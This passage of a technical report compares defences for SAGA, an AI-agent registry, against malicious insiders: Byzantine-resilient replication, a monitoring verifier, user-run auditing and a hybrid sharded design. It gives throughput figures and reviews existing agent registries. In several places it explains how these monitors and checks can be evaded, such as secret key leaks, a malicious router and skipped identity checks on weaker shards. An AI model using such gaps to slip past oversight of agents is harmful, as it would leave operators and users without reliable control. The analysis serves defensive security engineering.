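- Veritas with Tendermint: 1,742
- BigchainDB, which also uses Tendermint: 175

BigchainDB was faster than BlockchainDB, another Byzantine-resilient system, which processed 30 transactions per second. But it was ten times slower than the other system built on Tendermint. Ge and colleagues attribute this to BigchainDB's complicated and redundant checks, such as looking for duplicates of each transaction both in memory and in the database on disk. Storage explains little of the gap, because Veritas lost at most 22% of its throughput when they gave it the same MongoDB storage as BigchainDB.

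BigchainDB's throughput was 0.6% of the Kafka system's, close to the 1% that Laws and colleagues found for SAGA-BFT. Switching from Kafka to Tendermint made Veritas about 16 times slower, and BigchainDB's design accounts for roughly another factor of ten. A SAGA-BFT provider with a better database might therefore keep roughly 10% of SAGA's throughput. This is only a rough guess, since Ge and colleagues didn't test contact requests and used different hardware.

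Even BigchainDB could be fast enough for a small provider. If a company has 10,000 agents and each starts 20 new contacts a day, the provider receives an average of 2.3 requests a second. Ten times that rate at busy hours would still be far below the study's 175 transactions a second, although a contact request may take more work than one of those transactions.

### Faster Byzantine-resilient systems

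Hyperledger Fabric, a platform for private blockchains, allows a cleaner comparison because researchers tested both kinds of replication on it. In *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus Library for Hyperledger Fabric*, Barger, Manevich and colleagues (2021) replaced Fabric's Raft component with a Byzantine-resilient one and sized both groups of servers to tolerate two faults. In one data centre, the Byzantine-resilient version handled 2,500 transactions a second and Raft handled 13,000. With servers spread around the world, the figures were 1,200 and 3,000.

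Barger and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the work of creating and checking signatures. Their system's leader also waits for each block to commit before proposing the next, while Raft's leader can have several in progress at once. They chose to handle one block at a time, despite the loss of speed, because it makes replacing a failed leader much simpler and gave them more confidence that their code was correct.

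*Pesto* (Suri-Payer, Giridharan and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the usual slowdown. Other Byzantine-resilient databases generally put all transactions in a single order and process them one after another. Pesto's replicas process unrelated transactions in parallel and coordinate only when transactions might conflict. On TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's order processing, Pesto matched the throughput of unreplicated Postgres, a widely used database. It was up to 2.3 times faster than conventional Byzantine-resilient designs. On three shards it reached 3,949 transactions a second.

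This speed requires 5f+1 replicas, so tolerating one malicious replica takes six servers instead of four. If each server has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised rises from 0.06% with four replicas to 0.15% with six. The chance that at least one is compromised, and so can leak the registries, rises from 3.9% to 5.9%.

Pesto also wouldn't protect SAGA from a malicious controller. In Pesto, the client manages each transaction, and Suri-Payer and colleagues note that the database can't stop an authorised client from corrupting data through valid transactions. SAGA's controller would be that client, so the controller's replicas would still have to agree among themselves before changing Bob's policy. A popular agent could be another problem, because many callers would try to take keys from the same record at once, and such conflicts slow Pesto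 down.

Heraclius peaked at 110,000 operations a second on 256 servers. Lovejoy and colleagues compare this with about 1.4 million for PArSEC, a payment system that tolerates only crashes. Elsewhere in the paper, they give PArSEC's throughput as 118,000 transactions a second, or 944,000 operations a second at their stated rate of eight per transaction. Heraclius's throughput was therefore about 8% or 12% of PArSEC's, depending on which figure is right.

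The two tests also measured different operations, value lookups for Heraclius and whole transactions for PArSEC. Heraclius stopped getting faster beyond 32 groups of servers in each of its two layers, because the groups had to exchange more and more proofs. PArSEC was still speeding up in proportion to its size at the largest scale tested.

The most recent protocols can agree on the order of requests very quickly. In *Vantage* (Polyanskii, 2026), 100 servers on a simulated network covering ten regions ordered 250,000 small transactions a second, with a median latency just under half a second. These figures exclude the work of checking Bob's policy and updating his record, because Vantage is not a database, but they suggest that reaching agreement need not be a provider's bottleneck.

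Vantage saves time and bandwidth by not using digital signatures. A server can tell who sent it a message but can't prove this to anyone else. If SAGA used Vantage, a single replica couldn't give Alice's agent a certificate proving that the others had approved her request. Her agent would have to collect matching answers from several replicas, and Bob would have less evidence to show an outsider if something went wrong.

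| System | Byzantine-resilient version | What it was compared with | Share of throughput kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA-BFT | BigchainDB, 4 replicas | SAGA on RethinkDB, 3 replicas | About 1% |
| Veritas | 1,742 a second with Tendermint | 27,335 a second with Kafka | 6% |
| Heraclius | 110,000 a second | PArSEC, 944,000 to 1.4 million a second | 8–12% |
| Fabric, one data centre | 2,500 a second | 13,000 a second with Raft | 19% |
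| Fabric, worldwide | 1,200 a second | 3,000 a second with Raft | 40% |
| Pesto | 6 replicas for one fault | Postgres without replication | About 100% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different tasks, hardware and baselines. Pesto's figure would be lower if each system had the same number of machines. But the range is wide enough to show that 1% is not a general figure for the overhead of Byzantine resilience.

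### Building and running the defences

Adding Byzantine-resilient replication to a system means changing other parts of it too. In Fabric, Barger and colleagues had to change how servers check signatures and how a server that has fallen behind catches up. They modified the client software to send each transaction to every ordering server, so that a malicious one couldn't quietly drop it. An earlier team had built a separate Byzantine-resilient service for Fabric in 2018. Its performance was promising, but Fabric's developers didn't adopt it, partly because it would have meant maintaining two programs in two languages. Barger and colleagues also considered Tendermint, but found it too closely tied to its own blockchain and communication system.

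The developers of SAGA-BFT's controller would probably face similar problems. They could take the voting protocol from an existing library, but they would have to adapt the policy checks, the calls to the identity service and the agents' software themselves.

Staff could cost more than servers. If a team needs five engineers to provide cover around the clock, a provider that adds a separate team for the verifier needs ten. A provider with four independent teams, each running its own replicas, needs 20, and must also pay for writing separate versions of the software.

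Lovejoy and colleagues point out that operators of crash-tolerant systems already pay for careful code reviews, backups, intrusion detection and physical security. They argue that Byzantine-resilient replication could let an operator spend less on these. For an agent registry, the savings would probably be small. All the replicas could share a bug, and any one of them could leak private data, so the operator would still need most of the same precautions.

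Auditing places the smallest burden on the operator because the users do the work. SAGA-AUD needs no changes to the provider, and its main difficulty is finding enough volunteers to make the audits hard to recognise.

### False alarms and failed replicas

False alarms from SAGA-MON also take up engineers' time. In the earlier example with a 113 ms window, the provider would get about 14 a day. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, that would take seven hours a day.

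Automatic repairs would free the engineer but make the service more fragile. If replacing a replica took ten minutes, 14 replacements a day would leave the provider one replica short for 140 minutes, or about 10% of the time. In a group of three, one more crash during those minutes would stop the service. A one-second window would avoid most of the alarms that trigger these replacements.

Auditing can also produce false alarms, because a crash can make a permitted request fail. At four cycles a minute, an auditor makes 5,760 permitted requests a day. If one in 1,000 fails for innocent reasons, the auditor gets about six false alarms a day. Repeating each failed request once would reduce this to about two a year if the failures were independent. But an outage can last several minutes, so the auditor should wait before trying again.

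SAGA-BFT has no alarms of this kind, since the other replicas carry on without one that is slow or broken, but they run more slowly. When Cason and colleagues crashed 42 of 128 Tendermint replicas, throughput fell from 438 to 164 transactions a second, because the others had to wait for a timeout whenever it was a crashed replica's turn to propose. Pesto has no leader to wait for, but losing one replica still reduced its throughput by 14% to 24% when clients spread their requests evenly across the data.

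## Which defence suits which deployment

None of the three defences covers all six categories of attack. Byzantine-resilient replication (SAGA-BFT) prevents most of them. Monitoring (SAGA-MON) detects many of the same attacks after they have happened, and auditing (SAGA-AUD) mainly catches attacks that affect many users. The first row of the table gives the assumption that applies to each entire column, and the other rows add any further conditions.

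| Attack category | Replication | Monitoring | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption behind the column | At most f of 3f+1 replicas are malicious in each group, and agents check the replicas' answers | The verifier and its record of client traffic are honest | The provider can't recognise auditors and doesn't single out victims |
| Blocking access to the system | Prevents, if the network eventually delivers messages | Detects, if the provider answers the request | Misses, except at the auditor's own first registration |
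| Admitting users without an identity check | Prevents, if each replica can verify the identity service's answer | Misses, unless the operator also records traffic with that service | Detects |
| Extracting private data | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Blocking revocation and updates | Prevents, if the network eventually delivers messages | Detects, if the provider answers the request | Detects failed revocations, but doesn't test policy updates |
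| Allowing forbidden contact | Prevents, unless a replica leaks one-time keys | Detects once the provider has released the key, but misses secret leaks | Detects, if the auditor's own agents also get through |
| Blocking permitted contact | Prevents, if the network eventually delivers messages | Detects, if the provider answers the request | Detects, if repeated tests rule out a crash |

The replication column describes the complete design. An operator that made only the database Byzantine-resilient, as in the published benchmarks, would still be exposed to a single malicious controller server.

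### What the choice depends on

The right defence depends on which insider the operator or its users fear. Monitoring works against an engineer who can change the provider's code but can't reach the verifier. Replication works against any one administrator, as long as nobody controls more than f replicas in either group. If the operator's whole management is dishonest, neither defence is much use, because management runs both.

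The choice of defence also depends on who can install it. Only the operator can add replicas or a verifier, but users can audit without anyone's permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts agent deployments by the governance that participants share. One organisation may control every agent, several may accept common rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. The further a deployment is from having a single owner, the fewer controls an organisation can apply on its own.

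If an agent might disclose a bank account number, the harm would be permanent, so the defence has to act before the provider releases a key. Replication does this, and so would monitoring with a proxy that holds back each key until the verifier approves it. For a blocked meeting request, an alarm and a quick repair are usually enough.

Load matters mainly for replication. A company whose agents start a few contacts a second can probably use it for every agent, but a public provider with heavy traffic may have to reserve it for a small share of its agents.

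### Exposure and recovery

An attack continues until someone stops it, so the exposure, meaning the time during which the provider can do harm, is the detection delay plus the response time.

Suppose a malicious controller corrupts 1% of 10,000 requests a minute. A verifier with a one-second window detects this almost immediately, while an auditor with four useful checks takes 6.3 minutes on average. The table shows how many requests the controller corrupts under two kinds of response.

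| Defence | The provider keeps running during a ten-minute repair | The provider stops five seconds after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Auditing | About 1,600 | About 640 |

Monitoring detects the attack hundreds of times sooner, but this helps little if the provider keeps answering requests during the repair. Auditing would probably do worse than the table suggests, because the auditor first has to persuade the operator that something is wrong.

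Laws and colleagues propose reinstalling the compromised component from a trusted image, a saved copy of the software that the operator knows to be clean. Users can pause their agents in the meantime. In SAGA, a full recovery would probably need these steps:

1. **Stop the component.** Nobody can start new contacts, but agents with valid access tokens can keep talking.
2. **Pause the agents at risk.** Bob's agent refuses new one-time keys and cancels any token it has issued since the attack began. It can keep serving older contacts.
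3. **Reinstall the software.** The verifier may know only that the controller is at fault, so the operator should replace all the controller's replicas.
4. **Repair the records.** A clean program would faithfully enforce a false policy that the attacker left in the database.
5. **Replace keys and passwords.** Otherwise the attacker could return the same way, or keep signing false registrations with a stolen key.

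In the published algorithm, the verifier applies a change to its copy of the registries even after flagging the change as tampered, so the copy can contain the same false policy and is an unreliable backup for the fourth step. The operator would have to start from an older clean copy and replay the recorded requests. An operator that relied on auditing alone would have no record of requests and would need to ask users to check their own settings.

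Under SAGA-BFT, the operator can reinstall one replica while the others continue. But in a group of four, the remaining three must all respond during the repair. If the operator reinstalls a healthy replica by mistake, a malicious one among the other three can stop the service.

### A company that runs its own provider

A company with a private registry mainly faces threats from its own administrators, attackers who steal their passwords, and runaway agents. It can install any of the defences, and its traffic is likely to be light. SAGA-MON is probably the best starting point, provided that a separate security team runs the verifier and the registry's administrators can't log in to it.

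The same team could run audits, which would catch the skipped identity checks that SAGA-MON misses. Public auditors need many verified volunteers, but a company can create test employee accounts in its own identity service. The team would have to keep the list of these accounts secret from the registry's administrators, who could otherwise make the provider behave correctly only for them.

SAGA-BFT makes sense if the agents can make payments or reveal trade secrets, and if the company can divide the replicas among separate teams. For payment systems, Lovejoy and colleagues similarly favour Byzantine resilience for valuable applications that it can serve fast enough, and crash tolerance where scalability matters most. If one administrator would run all four replicas, the company would pay for replication but get little protection from insiders.

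### A provider on a public cloud

SAGA-MON, designed by Laws and colleagues, suits a provider that fears its own engineers or other customers of the same cloud. The cloud company runs the verifier, and the database sits on separate machines that are better protected than the rest of the provider. The verifier should not share a physical machine with the provider's containers, because an attacker who escapes from a container may be able to reach other programs there.

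The cloud company would have to agree to run a program that implements SAGA's rules, which is a much more specialised service than renting out servers. If it refused, the provider could hire another company to run the verifier. That company would see the decrypted requests, so the proxy should replace passphrases with hashes before passing the requests on.

Monitoring run by a cloud company does not protect a governance provider from that company. A provider worried about this threat needs replicas in at least four clouds, which means longer delays between replicas. This could be worthwhile for agents that handle money or medical records, but probably not for every calendar agent.

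### Users who distrust the operator

A user can't install a verifier on the provider's servers. Auditing is the only one of the three defences a user can adopt without the operator's help, but it is weakest against the attack that user has most reason to fear, in which the provider cheats only them. Auditing is still worthwhile for a group of users. It takes up some of the provider's capacity, but it requires no changes to the provider and would reveal one that had stopped enforcing its rules in general.

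Bob can protect himself better by relying less on the provider. His agent can check callers against its own copy of his policy, and he can upload one-time keys in small batches and keep a receipt for each contact. These steps would not stop the provider from admitting Mallory without an identity check or from turning away callers Bob wants to hear from.

If the operator will cooperate, users should ask for a public log with independent witnesses before asking for SAGA-BFT. An operator that controls all the replicas can make them agree on anything. Hiding a false entry from Bob's software would be much harder once outside witnesses had signed the log.

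### Rival organisations with a shared registry

Four competing companies that want their agents to deal with one another, but don't trust each other to run the registry, could each run one controller replica and one database replica of SAGA-BFT. No company could then change a decision alone, though two could if they colluded. Three rivals would need a fourth participant, such as an industry association. Competitors are also more independent of each other than teams under the same management, as long as they don't all rent servers from the same cloud.

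The main drawback is privacy, because each database replica holds all the contact policies and the counters that show which agents have been in touch. A company could therefore learn which suppliers its rivals were talking to without breaking any rule of the voting protocol.

Each company could instead run its own provider and let agents find each other across providers. Bob's company would enforce Bob's policy, so an insider at a rival couldn't override it. His company would still have to trust the rival's check that Alice is a real person. This is probably the better arrangement for companies that care more about secrecy than about a common rulebook.

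### Protection in the registries now in use

AGNTCY's *Agent Directory Service* follows this federated approach. It connects separately run directories through a distributed index, so agents can search across them without a central registry. AGNTCY is an open-source project under the Linux Foundation and lists Cisco, Dell, Google, Oracle and Red Hat on its technical steering committee.

Operators connect two directories by exchanging trust bundles, which let each side verify the other's certificates. AGNTCY (2026) describes a manual exchange for local tests and another for production that uses ordinary web certificates. According to AGNTCY's *Security Trust Model*, outside organisations may look up and fetch records and request credentials for copying them, but only the directory's own organisation may perform other operations.

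Each record's identifier is a hash of its contents, so a directory server can't alter a record without changing the identifier. AGNTCY's draft specification also has publishers sign records after logging in through a service such as GitHub or Google. These measures protect a record's contents, but they don't ensure that search results are complete. A malicious server could leave out a competitor's agent, or perhaps return an old record with a valid signature. Laws and colleagues point out that the design doesn't account for compromised servers in the distributed index.

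The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, which lists servers that offer tools to agents, is more centralised, with a single working group running it. At its launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) presented it as a common source that companies could copy into their own private registries. Publishers must prove they control the name they use, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. Maintainers can remove entries by hand, but Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and still in preview, with possible data resets.

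These checks guard against dishonest publishers. The Model Context Protocol working group's charter sets a target of 99.9% uptime, which allows almost nine hours of outages a year, but sets no target for detecting tampering by insiders. A false entry could also spread to the private copies unless their operators reviewed each change. The damage would differ from that in SAGA because the registry only publishes descriptions and doesn't decide who may contact whom.

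The Agent Name Service adds a public log. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intended to launch the service as an open standard. In the draft by Courtney and colleagues, a registration authority checks that an agent's owner controls a domain, then issues two certificates, one for the server and one that ties the agent's name to a particular version of its software. Insiders could still approve a false registration, but the log would record it.

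ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, relies on replication. Many independent computers check every change, so no single one can rewrite an agent's entry. But *ERC-8004* warns that it can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities are real or harmless.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. It found more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one working address. ERC-8004 also lets clients rate agents, but 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base showed signs of being fake identities under common control. A single review is enough to give an unrated agent a reputation, and typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

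Replication worked as intended here, because the blockchains accurately preserved what people submitted. SAGA-BFT would also preserve a false identity that had passed the outside identity service's check.

ERC-8004 also shows how an insider can get around replication. According to *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation*, a guide to one version of the registry software, the owner of a registry can replace its code. The guide advises owners to require several signatures or a waiting period for upgrades. Without such protection, someone who stole the owner's key could install new rules, and every honest computer on the blockchain would follow them. SAGA-BFT would have the same weakness if one person could send a software update to all its replicas.

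In *ERC-8004 in production*, a 2026 forum post, developers object that a single registry per blockchain lets one stolen key affect every agent. They have a vested interest in the argument because they run a separate registry for each collection of agents, but their reasoning is sound because dividing a registry limits the damage any one insider can do.

### SAGA-HYB

SAGA-HYB applies this idea to SAGA by splitting the provider into shards, each with its own controller, database and share of the users and agents. Some shards use Byzantine-resilient replication, and the others use ordinary replication with monitoring. Laws and colleagues also suggest keeping low-risk agents on shards that only tolerate crashes, although their security analysis assumes monitoring on every shard that isn't Byzantine-resilient. With n shards of equal size, a compromised controller or database can affect only about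 1/n of the records.

A router receives every request and forwards it to the shard that holds the target user or agent. Let R be the extra round trip to the router, b the number of Byzantine-resilient shards, and T_MON and T_BFT the latencies of the two kinds of shard. The average latency is

R + ((n − b) × T_MON + b × T_BFT) / n.

With one resilient shard in ten, the published average is 0.63 seconds, about twice that of ordinary SAGA. The ten shards alone average 0.54 seconds, so the router must add about 0.09 seconds. The paper's formula divides the router trip time, R, by ten, which would require an implausible trip of 0.9 seconds.

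Hardly any request takes the average time, because an agent on a monitored shard waits about 0.42 seconds, while one on the resilient shard waits about 2.5 seconds, which is slightly longer than under SAGA-BFT alone. The average also depends on every shard receiving the same number of requests. If the resilient shard received 30% of them, the average would rise to about 1.1 seconds.

Capacity is a tighter limit. If an ordinary provider can handle 10,000 contact requests a minute, the benchmarks imply that nine monitored shards could handle about 85,500 together, and the resilient shard only 100. With the other shards at full load, the resilient shard could take about one request in 850 before a queue formed. A faster database would help, but the operator would still have to choose carefully which agents to put on the resilient shard.

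SAGA-HYB also creates a privacy risk. The agents that most need protection are likely to have the most sensitive policies and contacts, and SAGA-HYB stores these together in one group of four database replicas, any of which could leak them all.

### The router

All traffic passes through the router, so the 1/n limit on damage doesn't apply to it. A malicious router could discard Bob's updates or cut off every user at once. It could also send a request for Bob's agent to a compromised shard that answered as if it held his record. If it decrypted the traffic, it could collect passphrases. Laws and colleagues built a router for their tests, but their attacker model covers only the controller and the database.

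Lovejoy and colleagues avoid this problem in Heraclius, where Byzantine-resilient groups of servers also do the routing. Clients can choose any of these groups and check a quorum certificate on each answer. This design adds two rounds of voting to each request.

A lower-overhead solution would be to reduce SAGA's reliance on an honest router. The provider could publish a signed table that lists each agent's shard and each shard's public keys. Alice's agent would look up Bob's shard and reject answers from any other shard. A bad router could then only delay or drop requests, and her agent could respond by contacting the shard directly.

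The resilient shard should maintain this table, because anyone who could change it without others' agreement could move Bob's agent to a weaker shard. The table also needs a version number so that the router can't replay an old copy. On monitored shards, the verifier's proxy should record requests before they reach the router, so that the record includes any requests the router drops.

### Contact between shards of different strength

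Laws and colleagues write that agents on a Byzantine-resilient shard get all of SAGA-BFT's safety guarantees. This holds for decisions made on that shard, but contact with other agents can depend on a weaker shard.

Suppose Bob's agent is on the resilient shard and Mallory registers on a monitored shard with a malicious controller. The controller skips her identity check and signs her agent's registration. When her agent asks to contact Bob's, the resilient shard applies his policy correctly. If his policy admits any calendar agent, she gets a key, and he cannot trace her. Monitoring her shard would probably not reveal the skipped check.

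The operator could prevent this by checking every new user's identity on the resilient shard. People register much less often than their agents make contact, so the extra load might be manageable. Alternatively, each shard could sign registrations with its own key, and Bob's policy could admit only agents from shards he trusts. A single signing key for the whole provider would be dangerous, because a malicious controller on the weakest shard could use it to vouch for any agent.

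Bob's account needs the same protection as his agent. SAGA can assign users and agents to shards separately, by their identifiers. If Bob's account were on a weaker shard than his agent, a malicious database there could replace his passphrase hash with Mallory's. She could then log in as Bob and submit a new policy, which the resilient shard might accept as his. The operator should keep each user on a shard at least as strong as the one that holds their most sensitive agent, or require users to sign their policies.

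When Bob's agent contacts Alice's, Alice's shard decides whether to allow it. If her shard is weaker than Bob's, a malicious server there can refuse his agent or withhold her agent's new address, and his shard can't correct this. Two agents that depend on reaching each other therefore both need to be on resilient shards. In a company where one sensitive agent deals with dozens of others, this could quickly fill those shards' limited capacity.
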